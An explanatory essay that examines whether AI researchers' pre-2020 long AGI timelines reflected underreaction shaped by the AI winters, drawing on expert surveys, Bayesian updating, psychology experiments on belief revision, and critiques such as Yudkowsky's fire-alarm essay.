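# Were pre-2020 long AGI timelines an underreaction shaped by the AI winters?

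## What AI researchers forecast before 2020, and what the AI winters were

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Before 2020, most researchers who answered surveys about AGI expected something like it around the middle of the twenty-first century or later. Many forecasts now give much earlier dates. Researchers may have had good grounds for the later dates, or they may have underreacted, meaning that they changed their beliefs less than the evidence available at the time warranted. One suspected cause of underreaction is the AI winters, periods when AI research lost funding and public interest after researchers had raised high hopes and disappointed them. On the usual account this had happened twice, and someone who remembered it might well have discounted good news.

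### Definitions and the making of a timeline

Definitions of AGI differ, which can shift a forecast by decades. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023) that an AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* that Legg has since distinguished "minimal" AGI, which handles the cognitive tasks that most people perform, from "full" AGI, which also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

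Most of the surveys used the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead of AGI. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom (2016) coined it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* because they feared that "artificial general intelligence" or "singularity" would associate their questionnaire with particular groups and opinions. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do the work of most professions at least as well as a typical person. Katja Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, kept the term but defined it more strictly, requiring that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the full wording, which AI Impacts reproduces in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), they told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to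 "think feasibility, not adoption," so a machine that could do a job counts even if no employer buys it.

A timeline is a forecast of when such a threshold will arrive, and people usually state it as the year by which arrival is 50% likely. That year is one point on a curve that gives the forecaster's probability of arrival by each future date. Surveyors ask for three points on the curve. They can fix the probabilities and ask for dates ("in how many years do you see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance?"), or fix the dates and ask for probabilities ("how likely is it within 10, 20 and 40 years?").

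Grace and colleagues gave each form to about half of their respondents. They then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to HLMI within t years, the group forecast is

F(t) = (1/N) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)],

and the headline date is the t at which F(t) reaches 50%. That date belongs to the averaged curve and need not be the answer of a typical respondent. The form of the question also matters. Among people whom the surveyors asked for dates, the median answer put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away. Among those whom they asked for probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was only 30%. The two forms are logically equivalent, and Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which gives better forecasts, so they averaged over both.

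### What the surveys found

Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. Of the 549 people polled, 170 replied. The overall median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for a 50% chance, and 2075 for a 90% chance. But 72 of the replies came from the AGI conferences, whose participants were committed to pursuing general AI directly, and their median for a 50% chance was also 2040. The median among the 29 top-cited authors who replied was 2050, which is probably a better guide to opinion among established researchers.

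In the best-known survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the topic, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. Grace and colleagues also compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. The aggregate forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 (by about 2025 and 2061).

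Individual answers varied widely. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia put the 50% date 30 years away, while those who took it in North America put it 74 years away. A separate subset of respondents answered a question about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 122 years away, although the two questions are close to equivalent.

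Baobao Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated the survey in late 2019 with authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They contacted 2,652 people, about 20% of whom responded, and used 296 responses in their forecasting analysis.

| Survey | Who replied | What respondents had to date | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups, including 29 of the 100 most-cited AI authors | A machine that can do the work of most professions no worse than a typical person | 2040 (top-cited authors: 2050) |
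| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 authors from NIPS and ICML 2015 | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | About 2061 (45 years) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 authors from NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML 2018 | Machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |

The twenty-year difference between the first two rows doesn't show that forecasts moved that much later, because Grace and colleagues set a harder threshold. They noted that looser definitions should produce earlier dates, other things being equal. Their sample also included no group of AGI enthusiasts.

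The second and third rows are easier to compare, because Zhang and colleagues re-analysed the 2016 answers with their own method, which takes the median of the fitted curves' parameters and is less sensitive to outliers. This method changes the 2016 date to 2058. Respondents therefore expected HLMI in 42 years in 2016 and in 41 years in 2019, even though the 2019 definition was less demanding. Zhang and colleagues also matched 49 people who answered in both years. As a group, they moved their date from 2062 to 2076. The shift was not statistically significant with so few people, but it gives no sign that three more years of progress had led them to expect HLMI sooner.

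Other polls of the period gave similar results. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh put a nearly identical HLMI question to a wider range of specialists, and Grace and colleagues report medians of 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. Walsh also polled non-experts who had read a news article about a poker-playing program. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports their forecast as 2039, more than 20 years earlier than the specialists' medians.

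Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran a survey at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. They asked when AI systems would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do, without referring to human-level AI. The median respondent saw a 50% chance of AI reaching 90% of these tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% doubled the forecast time, so any single date is best read with its definition.

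### People who expected AGI sooner

A few people published much earlier dates, mainly by extrapolating the growth of computing power. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, compared the human retina with computer-vision programs that did similar work. As Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, matching the retina seemed to take about a billion operations per second, and scaling up by the number of neurons gave 10 trillion for the whole brain. The historical fall in the price of computing then implied that a $10,000 machine would reach this level by about 2020 or 2030. A decade later, Moravec raised the requirement to 100 trillion operations per second, found that prices had been falling faster than before, and estimated that a $1,000 personal computer would meet it by about 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec argued that AI performance tends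 to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. The calculation needs this premise to forecast AI as well as hardware.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, predicted in the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires conversing indistinguishably from a person. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet on it with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor, as IEEE Spectrum notes in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. Kurzweil's method resembles Moravec's, but he added that knowledge of the brain was also growing exponentially and would supply the software in time. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument and objects that Kurzweil never measured the progress of software in years or compared it with that of hardware, so nothing shows that the two would be ready together.

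Legg (2009) made the most explicit forecast. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from the end of that year, gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI, 2028 as the expected value, and a 90% probability of arrival between 2018 and 2036. Legg argued that supercomputers would soon be powerful enough, that the remaining problem was algorithms, and that neuroscience was already showing what a workable design looked like. The commenter Carl Shulman asked how anyone could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when people with comparable knowledge disagreed. Legg answered that few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing, and that the handful who did had similar estimates, but conceded that this was probably a biased selection.

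In the 2023 interview with Patel, Legg still gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and traced this view to reading an earlier book by Kurzweil around 2001. Legg had reasoned that if computation and data both kept growing exponentially, people would have ever stronger reasons to find algorithms that could use them, and that in the 2020s a model could train on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. Legg's forecast is therefore not independent of Kurzweil's, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

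### The AI winters

Early researchers had been even more optimistic. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do." Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced these predictions to their original sources for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He warns that later writers often exaggerate the hype of the period, but accepts that several leading figures expected human-level machines within a few decades.

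Two official reports came to symbolize the disappointment that followed. In 1966 a US advisory committee concluded that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would soon, and the government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a critical report on AI in Britain, after which the British government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its AI funding around the same time. Many histories call the following years the first AI winter.

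Money returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow class of problems. The first commercial success, R1, configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Japan announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with their own programmes. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

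The phrase "AI winter" dates from the middle of this boom. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel discussion that senior researchers held at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. Drew McDermott of Yale opened the panel and described "deep unease" among people who had worked in AI for more than about four years. They worried that expectations had risen too high and that disaster would follow. McDermott urged colleagues to prevent an "AI Winter" by disciplining themselves and educating the public. An archived web article, *AI winter*, describes the feared chain reaction, in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends.

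Much of this soon happened. The same article dates the collapse of the market for Lisp machines, computers built for AI programming, to 1987. In 1988 the Strategic Computing Initiative, an American military programme, cancelled new spending on AI. Expert systems declined until about 1993, and the Japanese project quietly abandoned its original goals during the 1990s.

Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, disputes that there were two AI winters. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), he argues that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. According to his slides, membership of the main American computing society's special interest group on AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. This growth is hard to reconcile with a general collapse, though it is compatible with the British cuts and with a loss of confidence about distant goals. In a later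 column for the same magazine, Haigh writes that the real winter began when the expert-systems bubble burst and lasted two decades. By that dating, it ended only a few years before Müller and Bostrom sent out their questionnaire.

### Three explanations for the long forecasts

One explanation of the pre-2020 dates is that researchers underreacted. On this view, they remembered the failed predictions, favoured the status quo, and would not extrapolate the gains that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) was making with larger models, more data and more computation. Another is that the forecasts were reasonable given what people knew at the time. It may also be that survey respondents had not thought their answers through, in which case the surveys reveal little about how researchers weighed the evidence.

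## How to tell an underreaction from a cautious prior

Whether researchers underreacted depends on how their forecasts compare with the best forecast someone could have made from the evidence at the time. The outcome is a poor guide. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance has not necessarily made a mistake if it happens, because about one in ten such events should happen. If AGI arrived in 2030, that alone would not prove that someone who answered "2061" in 2016 had neglected evidence.

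### The formula and an example

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A forecaster starts from a prior, the probability held before taking the new evidence into account. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, divided by how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new, or posterior, odds. In logarithms, and with a weight λ for how fully the forecaster responds,

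log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + λ × log(likelihood ratio).

A forecaster with λ = 1 follows Bayes' theorem exactly. Underreaction is λ below 1, and overreaction is λ above 1.

Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance to HLMI within 20 years, and then sees a new result that is four times as likely if HLMI is that close as if it is not. The odds should rise from 1/9 to 4/9, which is a probability of 31%. If the researcher has λ = 0.5, the odds are multiplied by only the square root of 4, so they rise to 2/9, which is a probability of 18%.

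A colleague who starts at 5.3% (odds of 1 to 18) and responds fully to the same result also reaches odds of 2 to 9 and answers 18%. If a survey records only this answer, we cannot tell the biased researcher from the cautious one, whose only possible mistake is the starting figure.

Someone could also start at 10%, judge the result to be only twice as likely if HLMI is near as if it is not, update correctly on that judgment, and say 18%. In a laboratory this person would be wrong, because the experimenter sets the likelihood ratio, but nobody can look up the likelihood ratio for a program's victory at the board game Go. Any claim that AI researchers had λ below 1 therefore includes a claim about how strong the evidence was, and a critic can reject it by disputing that strength.

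### What could separate bias from caution

Earlier forecasts by the same people help most, because they show where each person started. The gap between the two researchers also widens as results accumulate. If two more results of the same strength appear, the cautious researcher should go from 18% to 78%, while the one with λ = 0.5 reaches only 47%. Zhang and colleagues provide a short record of this kind for 49 people whom they matched between the 2016 and 2019 surveys. As a group, these people did not move their date closer. But forecasters should change their dates only when something surprises them, so someone who in 2016 had expected roughly the progress of the next three years had no reason to change the date in 2019.

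The reasons researchers give for a low probability can help too. A researcher who names an ability that current systems lack and explains why more computation will not supply it has made an argument others can check, while one who mentions only the broken promises of the 1960s has not dealt with the newer evidence. But people don't always know why they hold a view, so their explanations are weaker evidence than a record of their forecasts.

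Predictions of nearer events can soon be checked. A cautious forecaster with sound judgment should date some milestones too early and others too late. If forecasters date nearly all of them too late, they probably gave recent progress too little weight. But the milestones are not independent, since one unforeseen advance can bring many of them forward at once.

One can isolate the effect of history by comparing the AGI forecasts of researchers who worked through an AI winter with those of equally informed colleagues who did not. If the first group gives later dates, current evidence cannot explain the difference. The comparison would not show which group was closer to the best forecast.

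### Conservatism, and when people update too much

Psychologists have measured λ directly, but none of the studies described here measured it in people forecasting AI. Any conclusion about AI researchers is therefore an inference from other tasks.

*Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes one of the classic experiments, which used bags of poker chips. Five students at the University of Michigan knew that a bag held either mostly red or mostly blue chips, and knew the exact proportions, such as 70 to 30. In each of 24 sequences, the experimenter drew 20 chips one at a time, returning each to the bag, and after every draw the students estimated the probability of each kind of bag. All five revised their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern psychologists call conservatism. Where Bayes' theorem gave more than 99.9%, students typically answered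 between 80% and 90%.

In a follow-up that fitted the same equation to 15 students, individual values of λ ranged from about 0.15 to 0.76. Suppose a bag is equally likely to be mostly red or mostly blue, with a 70 to 30 split, and a sample from it has eight more red chips than blue. The sample justifies 99.9% confidence that the bag is mostly red, but someone with λ = 0.25 would say 84%. Edwards notes that the students behaved as though they did not believe what the experimenter had told them about the bags. AI researchers had better grounds for distrust, because nobody had told them how closely a benchmark score was connected to general intelligence.

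If conservatism, a general reluctance to update, shaped the forecasts, researchers of every age should have moved their predicted dates closer after major advances, but by too little. They should also have been slow to respond to bad news. In 1988, conservatism would have left researchers too optimistic after the expert-systems bubble burst, so it does not explain why memories of failure in particular would last.

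People don't always update too little. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that conservatism shrank as each chip carried less information. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting and financial markets. They explain that people know which way to update but not exactly how far, so the size of their updates varies less than the strength of the evidence. By this account, a researcher in the 2010s might have overreacted to each new demonstration, if each was weak evidence about AGI, and underreacted to a long and regular trend.

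Whether people underreact also depends on the kind of question they are asked. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) reports that participants given the same information underreacted when inferring a hidden state and overreacted when forecasting a future outcome. An AGI timeline involves both tasks, since a researcher has to judge whether current methods lead to AGI and then put a date on it. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) describes a similar split in earlier work, with laboratory studies of inference mostly finding underreaction and surveys of economic and financial forecasts mostly finding overreaction, especially at longer horizons. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) likewise predicts overreaction in complex environments. AGI forecasts are complex and look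 decades ahead, so these findings count against assuming that researchers underreacted.

### Change in stable and unstable settings

A forecaster in 2016 also had to judge whether AI had entered a new period in which the old rate of progress no longer applied. Massey and Wu (2005) studied a simple version of this problem in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. A computer drew balls from a mostly red urn and could switch permanently to a mostly blue one before any draw. Participants knew the probability of a switch, which ranged from 2% to 20% per draw, and the share of red balls in each urn, which ranged from 60% and 40% in the most similar pair to 90% and 10% in the most different. In the first study, 40 participants each saw 18 sequences of ten balls and, after each ball, estimated the probability that the computer had switched urns.

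Participants paid attention mainly to the balls and too little to the system that produced them, which Massey and Wu call system neglect. When switches were common and the urns very different, a blue ball should typically have raised participants' estimates of the probability of a switch by 23 percentage points, but they raised them by about 12. A later study asked 50 students to predict the colour of the next ball. In the setting with the most frequent switches and clearest signals, they did not predict blue until the true probability of a switch had reached 90% on average. In the most stable and noisy setting, they predicted blue at 11%, far too early.

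The direction of the error in AI forecasts therefore depends on how quickly the field was changing and how reliably its results signaled change. If machine learning was changing quickly in the 2010s and its results were clear signs of that change, system neglect would have made the forecasts too long. If real turning points were rare and impressive results were a poor guide to them, it would have made researchers overreact to those results. The second description fits the early 1980s fairly well, when R1 saved its owner a great deal of money but expert systems did not lead to general intelligence. Researchers disagreed about which description fitted deep learning, and the experiment cannot settle that disagreement.

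How participants answered also affected how much they reacted. When they reported probabilities in the first study, they mostly underreacted, but when they predicted red or blue in the prediction study, they changed their minds 42% more often than they should have. Massey and Wu suggest that people can adjust a probability in small steps from their last answer, while a prediction of red or blue can only stay the same or switch. Similarly, a researcher could have switched quickly to working on deep learning and still barely changed a stated date for AGI.

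### Anchoring and the status quo

Anchoring means staying too close to a starting value. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect, even though the number was irrelevant.

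An AI researcher might have anchored on an earlier personal forecast, a published survey result or a customary phrase such as "forty years away". The repeated surveys give some support to anchoring on a customary phrase, because the expected wait hardly shortened between 2016 and 2019. But researchers who saw no unusual progress could have given similar answers without any anchor.

Anchoring on the old predictions doesn't obviously explain long timelines. Herbert Simon's figure was twenty years, and a researcher who stayed too close to that number would have given a date that was too early. For anchoring to lengthen a forecast, the researcher must have anchored on the prediction's failure, for example by starting from the idea that such claims never come true. Anchoring can explain almost any date unless someone specifies the anchor before looking at the forecasts.

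Tversky and Kahneman also asked about uncertain quantities in two ways that resemble the two forms of the HLMI question. One group gave values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, at which they would accept odds of 9 to 1. A second group saw the first group's median values and stated the odds themselves. They should also have answered 9 to 1, but their median was 3 to 1, closer to even odds. The gap in the 2016 AI survey does not follow this pattern. A pull towards even odds would have kept the stated probability for 40 years near 50%, but the median answer was 30%, so something else must have lowered it.

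Status-quo bias is a preference for whatever is already in place. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave questionnaires to 486 students and asked many of them to divide water between a town and farmers during a drought. The versions differed only in how much the previous commissioner had allotted to the town. The average student gave the town 153,000 acre-feet when that figure was 100,000, 183,000 when it was 200,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000. Raising the previous allotment by 200,000 acre-feet therefore raised the students' average by about 50,000. A preregistered replication, *Revisiting status quo bias*, repeated four other scenarios from the questionnaire and found strong support for the bias in three.

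These were choices about what to do, so it is uncertain whether the same bias affects probability estimates. If a similar bias affected forecasts, researchers would have treated a world without AGI as the default and asked for unusually strong evidence before expecting that to change. They might also have favoured the methods on which they had built their careers over the idea that larger networks would be enough. Samuelson and Zeckhauser argue that scientists cling to established theories, and cite 17 observers who saw Uranus before anyone recognised it as a planet. This example doesn't test the claim, and it omits the many new theories that scientists were right to resist. It is also unclear what the status quo was. Moravec and Kurzweil took it to be the steady growth of computing power, which led them to early dates. People who underestimate exponential growth could reach late dates without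 any attachment to the status quo.

Sticking with an old answer can be sensible, too. Samuelson and Zeckhauser note that when analysis takes a lot of effort, a person may reasonably do it once and rely on the result until circumstances change. Most machine-learning researchers had no professional need to revise an AGI forecast every year. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students, when told of status quo bias, doubted that it had affected them, which is one reason to be careful with forecasters' explanations of their own views.

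### The lasting effect of lived experience

The closest parallel to the idea that AI winters had a lasting effect on researchers is a study of investors. Malmendier and Nagel's *Depression Babies* (2009) tested whether people who had lived through poor markets took fewer financial risks later. According to NBER's summary of the paper, *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (2009), the economists used survey data on American households from 1964 to 2004 to calculate a weighted average of the stock and bond returns each household had lived through. Households that had experienced worse stock returns were less likely to own stocks, after allowing for age, survey year and other household characteristics. They were also more pessimistic about future returns. Recent years had the strongest effect, but early experiences still mattered decades later. According to the World Bank's *Depression babies*,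 people who had been teenagers or adults in the Great Depression owned stocks at less than half the rate of other age groups.

The effect may not be universal. *About depression babies and red diaper babies* (Cordes and Dierkes, 2017) found that the economic growth people had lived through predicted stock ownership among those raised in West Germany, but not among those raised under communism. People's education may influence what they learn from a boom or a slump.

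Applied to AI, the investor study suggests that researchers who were working when the expert-systems market collapsed should have given later dates for AGI than those who entered the field during the rise of deep learning. Comparing forecasts by seniority could reveal this difference. The study also suggests that recent successes should have affected everyone's forecasts, and newcomers' most of all. This mechanism gives little reason to expect long timelines from young researchers who had only read about the winters.

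Such an effect need not involve underreaction to deep learning. Suppose a researcher in the mid-1980s gave HLMI an 18% chance within some period, and the collapse that followed should have halved the odds, lowering the probability to 10%. The shaken researcher instead divides the odds by four and ends at 5.3%. Years later, the result with a likelihood ratio of 4 appears. The researcher responds to it fully and reaches 18%, but the best forecast would be 31%. The forecast is too low only because the researcher overreacted to the winter, with λ = 2.

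## The case that long timelines were an underreaction

The best-known pre-2020 attack on long timelines is a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AGI. Some people in AI wanted to wait for a sign that AGI was close before working on how to control it. Yudkowsky replied that there would be no sign that everyone accepted, and that AGI would still look decades away to most experts shortly before someone built it.

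Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students completed a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10%. Yudkowsky doubted that the second group thought a fire any less likely. He thought they were afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works by removing that fear. He argued that AI has no such alarm, so researchers look at their calm colleagues and stay calm too.

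This differs from the underreaction that psychologists measure in poker-chip experiments, because a researcher could update fully in private and still say "decades" in public. Surveys are a partial check on whether that happened, since people filling in a questionnaire alone have less to fear from colleagues, and they also gave long timelines. But someone who has said "decades" for years may give the same answer without reconsidering it.

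### Why experts might not see AGI coming

Yudkowsky drew his historical evidence from flight and nuclear physics. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and he oversaw the first one three years later. Yudkowsky argued that if the people closest to the work could be so wrong, everyone else should expect to do worse. His reasoning was that the most advanced group in a field determines when an invention arrives, and the average expert doesn't know what that group knows.

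He argued that "I don't see how to do this" feels the same whether a technology is two years away or decades away, not that "fifty years" always means two. People had also said that flight was decades away when it really was. In Bayesian terms, the feeling has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should hardly move a forecast in either direction.

Yudkowsky listed three reasons that prominent researchers gave in popular articles for thinking AGI was far off. They did not know how to build it with present tools, they knew how much work it took to get even modest results, and they saw every day how stupid their systems were. He thought the second reason especially weak, because tools improve. He asked on Twitter how many years back one would have to go to find a time when the whole field's best work with neural networks was something a graduate student could now do in a week. The most common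 answer in this informal poll, from people whose credentials he didn't know, was five years. If that figure is roughly right, a researcher who judged AGI by the tools of 2017 was ignoring about four such improvements in the next twenty years.

Yudkowsky mentions the AI winters only in passing in the essay. He expected "historical bad feelings about AI winters caused by hype" to help keep experts from saying that AGI was near, even after striking advances. In his account, these feelings add to a social pressure that would exist anyway.

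The essay's main example of evidence that experts may have neglected is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had recently beaten some of the world's best Go players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 using methods that were of little use outside chess, so its win mostly showed that chess was easier than people had thought. AlphaGo relied on more general learning methods. Yudkowsky wrote that it had significantly changed his mind about how hard human learning abilities would be to match, but that nobody knew whether a victory at Go meant AGI within ten years.

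In the essay, Yudkowsky therefore argues more against confidence than for an early date. A forecaster who accepted his argument would have spread the probability of AGI over many more years, including the next few. The averaged forecast from the 2016 survey was already somewhat spread out in this way, with a 10% chance of HLMI by about 2025. Yudkowsky's criticism applies better to people who dismissed the early years altogether.

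### The question to the panel

Before he wrote the essay, Yudkowsky attended a conference where most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, two people tentatively named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, where the best recent result was between 50% and 60%.

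A Winograd schema tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. Random guessing gets half of these questions right, and people get about 95%. Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2010 as a measure of common sense.

Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panellists had no model of progress in AI. He reasoned that anyone who could rule out AGI for decades should easily be able to name much smaller things that AI would not do within two years. He concluded that people said "decades" mostly to dampen hype and win approval. He saw the gap between the answers to the 2016 survey's two wordings as further evidence that nobody had worked the answer out.

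The silence has more innocent explanations. Even someone with a good model of AI progress would have to search for the easiest task that is safely out of reach, and few people have done that in advance. Panellists also risked looking foolish if they named something that soon happened, and would get little credit for being right. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room, and Yudkowsky noted that the panel knew he might set his company to work on whatever they named.

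Someone can also be sure that AGI is distant without being sure about any single task. Suppose AGI requires 20 separate abilities, and each has an 80% chance of arriving within ten years. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all of them by then is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

A researcher with this model would be 99% confident that AGI is more than ten years away, yet could not name one ability that surely won't arrive in that time. But this result assumes that the abilities arrive independently. If a single method could supply all 20, the chance of AGI within ten years would be as high as 80%. The panel's confidence was reasonable if they had reason to think each missing ability needed its own solution, but Yudkowsky's question could not show whether they did.

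The Winograd prediction turned out to be correct, but only by a matter of months. By Yudkowsky's reckoning, its two years ran out around the end of 2018. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces the scores. In the only competition, held in 2016, the best program scored 58%. Yudkowsky reported an unexpected advance to about 70% within months of the panel, but Kocijan and colleagues describe a system of Kocijan's, which reached 72.5% in May 2019, as the first to do much better than chance. In June 2019 another group reached 89.0% on a related set of problems, and in November a third reached 90.1% on the standard one. Anyone who had expected the flat scores of the preceding years to continue much longer would have been badly wrong.

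The result's implications for AGI are less clear. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that a program can solve the schemas without common sense. They cite later experiments in which scores fell significantly after researchers corrected for lax scoring, flawed examples and knowledge leaking from the training data. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a 2011 email that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one narrow problem. Yet the programs that succeeded were language models trained on large collections of text, the approach that later produced ChatGPT. Although the schemas were a poor test of common sense, the programs' success on them was an early sign of how much that approach could do.

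### Are flight and fission good evidence?

The historical examples are weaker than they look. Michael Aird examined them in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020) because both Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord had relied on them. The only evidence for Wilbur Wright's prediction is a speech he gave in 1908. He may have misremembered or embellished the story, or he may have been venting frustration in 1901 rather than making a forecast. Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked what he meant, said ten percent, so this single case does not show that he judged badly.

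Another favourite example is Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, who dismissed harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933. According to Ord, Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next morning. But the timing was not a coincidence, because Rutherford's confidence had annoyed Szilard and spurred him to look for a way to do it. Historians also dispute whether it happened overnight.

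Selection is a more serious problem. Aird suggests that stories of spectacular expert errors would be almost as easy to find if experts' technology forecasts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time. If so, we can learn very little from these stories about how often experts are wrong. Many technologies that experts called distant did turn out to be distant, but people rarely retell those forecasts because nothing surprising happened.

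One commenter on Aird's post replied that Fermi's exact figure hardly matters. The commenter argued that Fermi was one of the best-informed people in the world, and that his thinking a chain reaction was probably impossible only a few years before he produced one shows how hard such forecasts are. That seems right, but it supports uncertainty more than underreaction, because Fermi can't have neglected the decisive information if it did not exist in 1939.

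### People who say they were wrong

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, several people who had expected AGI to be far away have publicly explained their mistake. The reasons they give are useful, though hindsight can make a past error look more avoidable than it was.

In a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it was thousands of years away. His uncertainty, as he put it, was "in the exponent", and he thought of it as radical. Looking back in *On being wrong about AI* in December 2023, he saw that he had demanded proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, and never from those who predicted that things would stay roughly the same.

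Taken literally, uncertainty in the exponent gives early dates a fair share of the probability. Suppose someone thinks AGI will take between 10 and 10,000 years and considers each tenfold range (10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000, and 1,000 to 10,000) equally likely, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The probability of arrival within T years is then

P(T) = log₁₀(T/10) / 3, for T between 10 and 10,000.

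This gives a 10% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 23% chance within 50. If the range starts at one year instead of ten, the chance within 20 years rises to 33%. Aaronson gave no such range, and nothing known in 2009 determined where it should start. But nobody this uncertain could safely assume that AGI was more than two decades away.

Putting the burden of proof on one side amounts to starting with a low prior for change and waiting for strong evidence. That is often sensible, since most announced revolutions don't happen. But a low prior needs support from a record of similar cases, and ignorance about AI was no substitute for one. By his own account, Aaronson moved quickly once he saw strong evidence during the pandemic, and he later took a two-year position at OpenAI. His main error was therefore his starting point, not underreaction in the strict sense. He came closer to underreacting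 in 2014, when it struck him that someone could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet, but he assumed that the experts had a good reason for not trying.

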